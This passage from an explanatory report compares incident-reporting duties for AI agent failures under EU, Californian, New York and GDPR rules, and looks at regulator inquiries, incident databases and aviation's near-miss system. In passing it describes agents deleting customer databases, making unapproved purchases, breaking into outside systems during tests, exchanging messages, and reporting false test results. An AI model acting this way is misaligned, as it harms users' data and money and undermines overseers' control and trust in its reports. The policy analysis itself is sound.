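It is unclear whether Anthropic had to report the deleted database under the Code, because neither the Code nor the Act sets a numerical threshold for "serious harm to property" or defines whether data is property. Railway restored PocketOS's data within two days, which makes the harm look less serious. If the data had been lost permanently and several rental firms had closed, Anthropic would have found it much harder to argue that there was nothing to report.

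The US answer is clearer. Both states define property to include intangible property, so data may well count, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. At $100,000 per customer, a fault would have to affect more than 10,000 customers, and a lawyer could still argue that these were separate incidents. The model must also have carried out a cyberattack, done something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or done one of the other things on the list, and a careless clean-up might not qualify.

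Lemkin's experience with Replit is excluded for another reason. The fourth category is the closest thing in either law to a near-miss report, because it covers deception that hasn't hurt anyone yet. But it applies only when a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, so it doesn't cover a model that gives a customer false test results.

Theft is on the list of crimes, but Fowler's grocery order falls far below the threshold. A million orders like it would total about $31 million, roughly 3% of that amount.

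The false tip named nobody and no investigator saw it. If it had sent armed officers to the wrong house, the EU definition would probably cover a serious injury to a resident, because it includes indirect harm. In California and New York, reporting would depend on whether Anthropic had lost control of the model, and neither law defines "loss of control". Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how much computing power it used to train Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a frontier model. If it isn't, Anthropic would be "encouraged, but not required" to report under California law.

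New York nearly had a wider definition. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". All three events fit that description, but the behaviour also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A wrong grocery order wouldn't meet that test, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's break-ins might have. Under the final law, most behaviour of this kind is reportable only after somebody is hurt.

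California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents. California's channel is already open, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for confidential reports. The form asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so someone who has lost a folder will struggle to complete it. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. Neither state's channel will recover files or money, and people can't sue under New York's law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

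In the EU, anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also complain directly to the European Commission if the model's maker has failed to report a serious incident. They do this through the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

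### When an agent loses or exposes personal data

The GDPR's definition of a data breach covers accidental destruction and loss as well as theft. A business in the EU whose agent deletes its customer records has probably suffered a breach, even if no outsider was involved and nobody read the data.

The "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. A "processor", a company that only handles data for somebody else, must alert the controller.

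If the rental firms using PocketOS had been European, they would probably have been the controllers and PocketOS a processor. PocketOS would have had to tell them of the loss promptly, and each firm would have had 72 hours from learning of it to notify the authority. The data came back within two days, so some firms might have decided that the risk was too low to notify. They would still have had to record what happened and why they didn't notify. A clinic that couldn't see its patients' medication records for two days should notify the authority.

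Data exposure is usually simpler to classify. Meta's engineers could see user data without authorization. If that included Europeans' data, the exposure would have been a breach under the GDPR, whether or not anyone misused the data.

The 72-hour rule is harder to apply when someone else's agent breaks in. In Anthropic's January incident, a model read one person's private information in an outside organisation's system. That organisation would normally be the controller, but it had no reason to start counting the 72 hours until it learned of the access. Anthropic itself did not discover the access until August.

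These rules may become looser. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, and within 96 hours. The proposed GDPR changes are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so the developer whose agent deleted his wife's photos would have had nobody to notify.

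In the United States, state data breach laws generally apply when someone obtains certain kinds of personal information without permission. They may apply if an agent downloads a customer list, but usually don't if it only deletes the list.

### What regulators are investigating

Official inquiries have so far relied more on general powers than on incident reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry began in the summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

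Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena compels a company to provide evidence, but doesn't mean the company broke the law.

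The FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices fits everyday agent failures better than the state AI laws do. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, so if an agent regularly bought things without asking, the FTC could consider the combined cost. The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints, but it looks for patterns in them, so US customers have good reason to report an unauthorised purchase there as well as ask for a refund.

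The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, which cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Both companies had already disclosed break-ins by their agents during tests. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

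Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. Two provisions support this argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release.

The exemption is strongest for a model that no customer could use yet and much weaker for one already on sale. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, which companies often use in security tests. Under the Code, a company's own use of its model also counts as use. Under Article 2, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer that they never meant to test in the real world, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended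 purpose" outside a simulated environment.

It isn't clear who would win. If the companies did, the law would have an odd gap. OpenAI would have to report to the AI Office within five days if a customer's agent broke into Hugging Face, but might not have to if its own agent did the same thing during a test. On the stricter reading, OpenAI had to report by 25 July 2026, five days after it found evidence that its agents were involved. It isn't publicly known whether it did.

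### How events get into public databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which depends on people sending in links. A user submits a link to a published account, with details such as its title, author and date, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. Each incident page collects the accounts and names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those harmed.

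Someone whose loss never reached the press can publish their own account and submit it to an incident database. The account should include the product, the version, the permission mode, the time and whether the data was recovered, and leave out passwords and other people's information. If the files are recovered later, the user should also submit a link showing this. Otherwise the record may still list the data as lost, as the OECD's entry on Replit did by keeping the phrase "permanent data loss".

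The OECD's monitor instead uses software to collect news articles about AI and group those that seem to concern the same event. AI models then classify them, and nobody has to contact the user or the vendor. The OECD has said it might add direct submissions from the public, but the monitor has relied on the news, so a person with a private complaint has had no dependable way to get it recorded there.

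People can use both to check whether a failure has happened before. A vendor designing a file clean-up feature, for example, could find Shumer's case in minutes and test for the same fault. Researchers also use them to study trends. Pustozerova and colleagues plot incidents from the OECD monitor over time and find that a large fraction involve language models and agents.

Public incident databases are poor tools for finding the causes of failures because they rely on what people have chosen to make public, which seldom includes the activity logs. A news article about the PocketOS deletion, for example, can't show which Cursor settings were on, even if it quotes the agent's admission of fault.

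The databases also can't be used to calculate failure rates. Reporters are more likely to hear about a founder with a large following than about a student who lost 700 GB of data, so the number of entries depends partly on who the victims were. The databases don't record how many sessions ended without trouble. If entries about agents doubled in a year while the number of sessions grew tenfold, and coverage stayed the same, the failure rate per session would have fallen by 80%, but a chart of entries would show only a steep rise. A company may have many entries because its product is unreliable, because it has many customers or because it is unusually open about failures.

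### What aviation does differently

Aviation has a compulsory reporting system for accidents and a confidential one for smaller mistakes. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident or certain serious incidents and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders.

Near misses in aviation mostly go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has existed since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send an account to NASA, which runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's analysts can call the pilot to clarify details. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot and add the account to a public database.

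Pilots have a good reason to take part. The FAA generally won't impose a penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. It also can't use the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, unless they involve an accident or a crime.

AI has no equivalent. California keeps incident reports out of public records, but its Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general, who enforces the law, can both pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. The reporting rules contain no promise of leniency. In the EU, the Commission's position is that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which calls it doubtful that this will hold in practice. Neither arrangement gives an engineer much reason to volunteer a near miss that nobody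 else knows about.

The comparison is limited because a pilot usually knows what happened in the cockpit, whereas a user whose files have vanished often can't tell which command ran. The most valuable accounts would come from the vendor's engineers and outside testers, who can read the logs but may fear for their jobs or contracts. A confidential reporting system for AI should therefore be designed mainly for them. For example, the OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in late May might have used one.

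Aviation investigators also have a more developed way to describe causes. Ezell and colleagues mention a four-level classification that runs from the unsafe act itself, through the conditions that led to it and poor supervision, to the organisation's own practices. In OpenAI's case, an investigator who stopped at the first level would blame the agents and miss the decision to resume the tests and the lack of a shared record between teams.

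Even aviation can't get failure rates from voluntary reports. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is. The industry can calculate accident rates because operators must report every accident and the total number of flights is known.

### Compulsory or voluntary reports

The main case for compulsory reporting is that voluntary disclosure penalises the companies that disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts of their agents' break-ins and now face inquiries on two continents. Google reportedly did not disclose its model's test incident until a newspaper asked. If every company had to report, those that are open about incidents would no longer look worse than competitors that now stay silent.

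But mandatory reporting depends on the vendor's monitoring. The deadlines in all these laws start when a company discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, so a company that never searches its records may never have to report one. Even a one-hour deadline would not have started for Anthropic's January incident until the company found it. The Code's duty to look for incidents is therefore at least as important as its deadlines.

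If the threshold were so low that a vendor had to file a formal report for every unwanted purchase or deleted folder, regulators would receive thousands of reports that they had no staff to read, and lawyers would write most of them as cautiously as possible. A small company might spend the first day after a failure filling in forms instead of helping the customer. Several regulators may also want the same facts in different formats, though both US states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted.

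It would probably be best to require companies to report confirmed serious harm and any case where an agent gets into an outsider's system without permission, whether the agent belonged to a customer or was part of a test. Near misses could go to a separate body that cannot punish anyone and removes names before publishing reports. That body would cost money, and it would still have to tell the authorities about any immediate danger.

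For smaller failures, regular totals would be more useful than individual reports. Each quarter, a vendor could publish the number of wrongful deletions and unapproved purchases it had confirmed, alongside the number of sessions in each permission mode. The figures would still miss losses that nobody reported, and a company with better monitoring would look worse at first. But they would let a customer compare the risk of full-access mode with that of the default mode, which neither current laws nor public databases make possible. California's first anonymised summary of critical safety incidents, due in 2027, won't allow this comparison because it will include almost none of the failures that users report.
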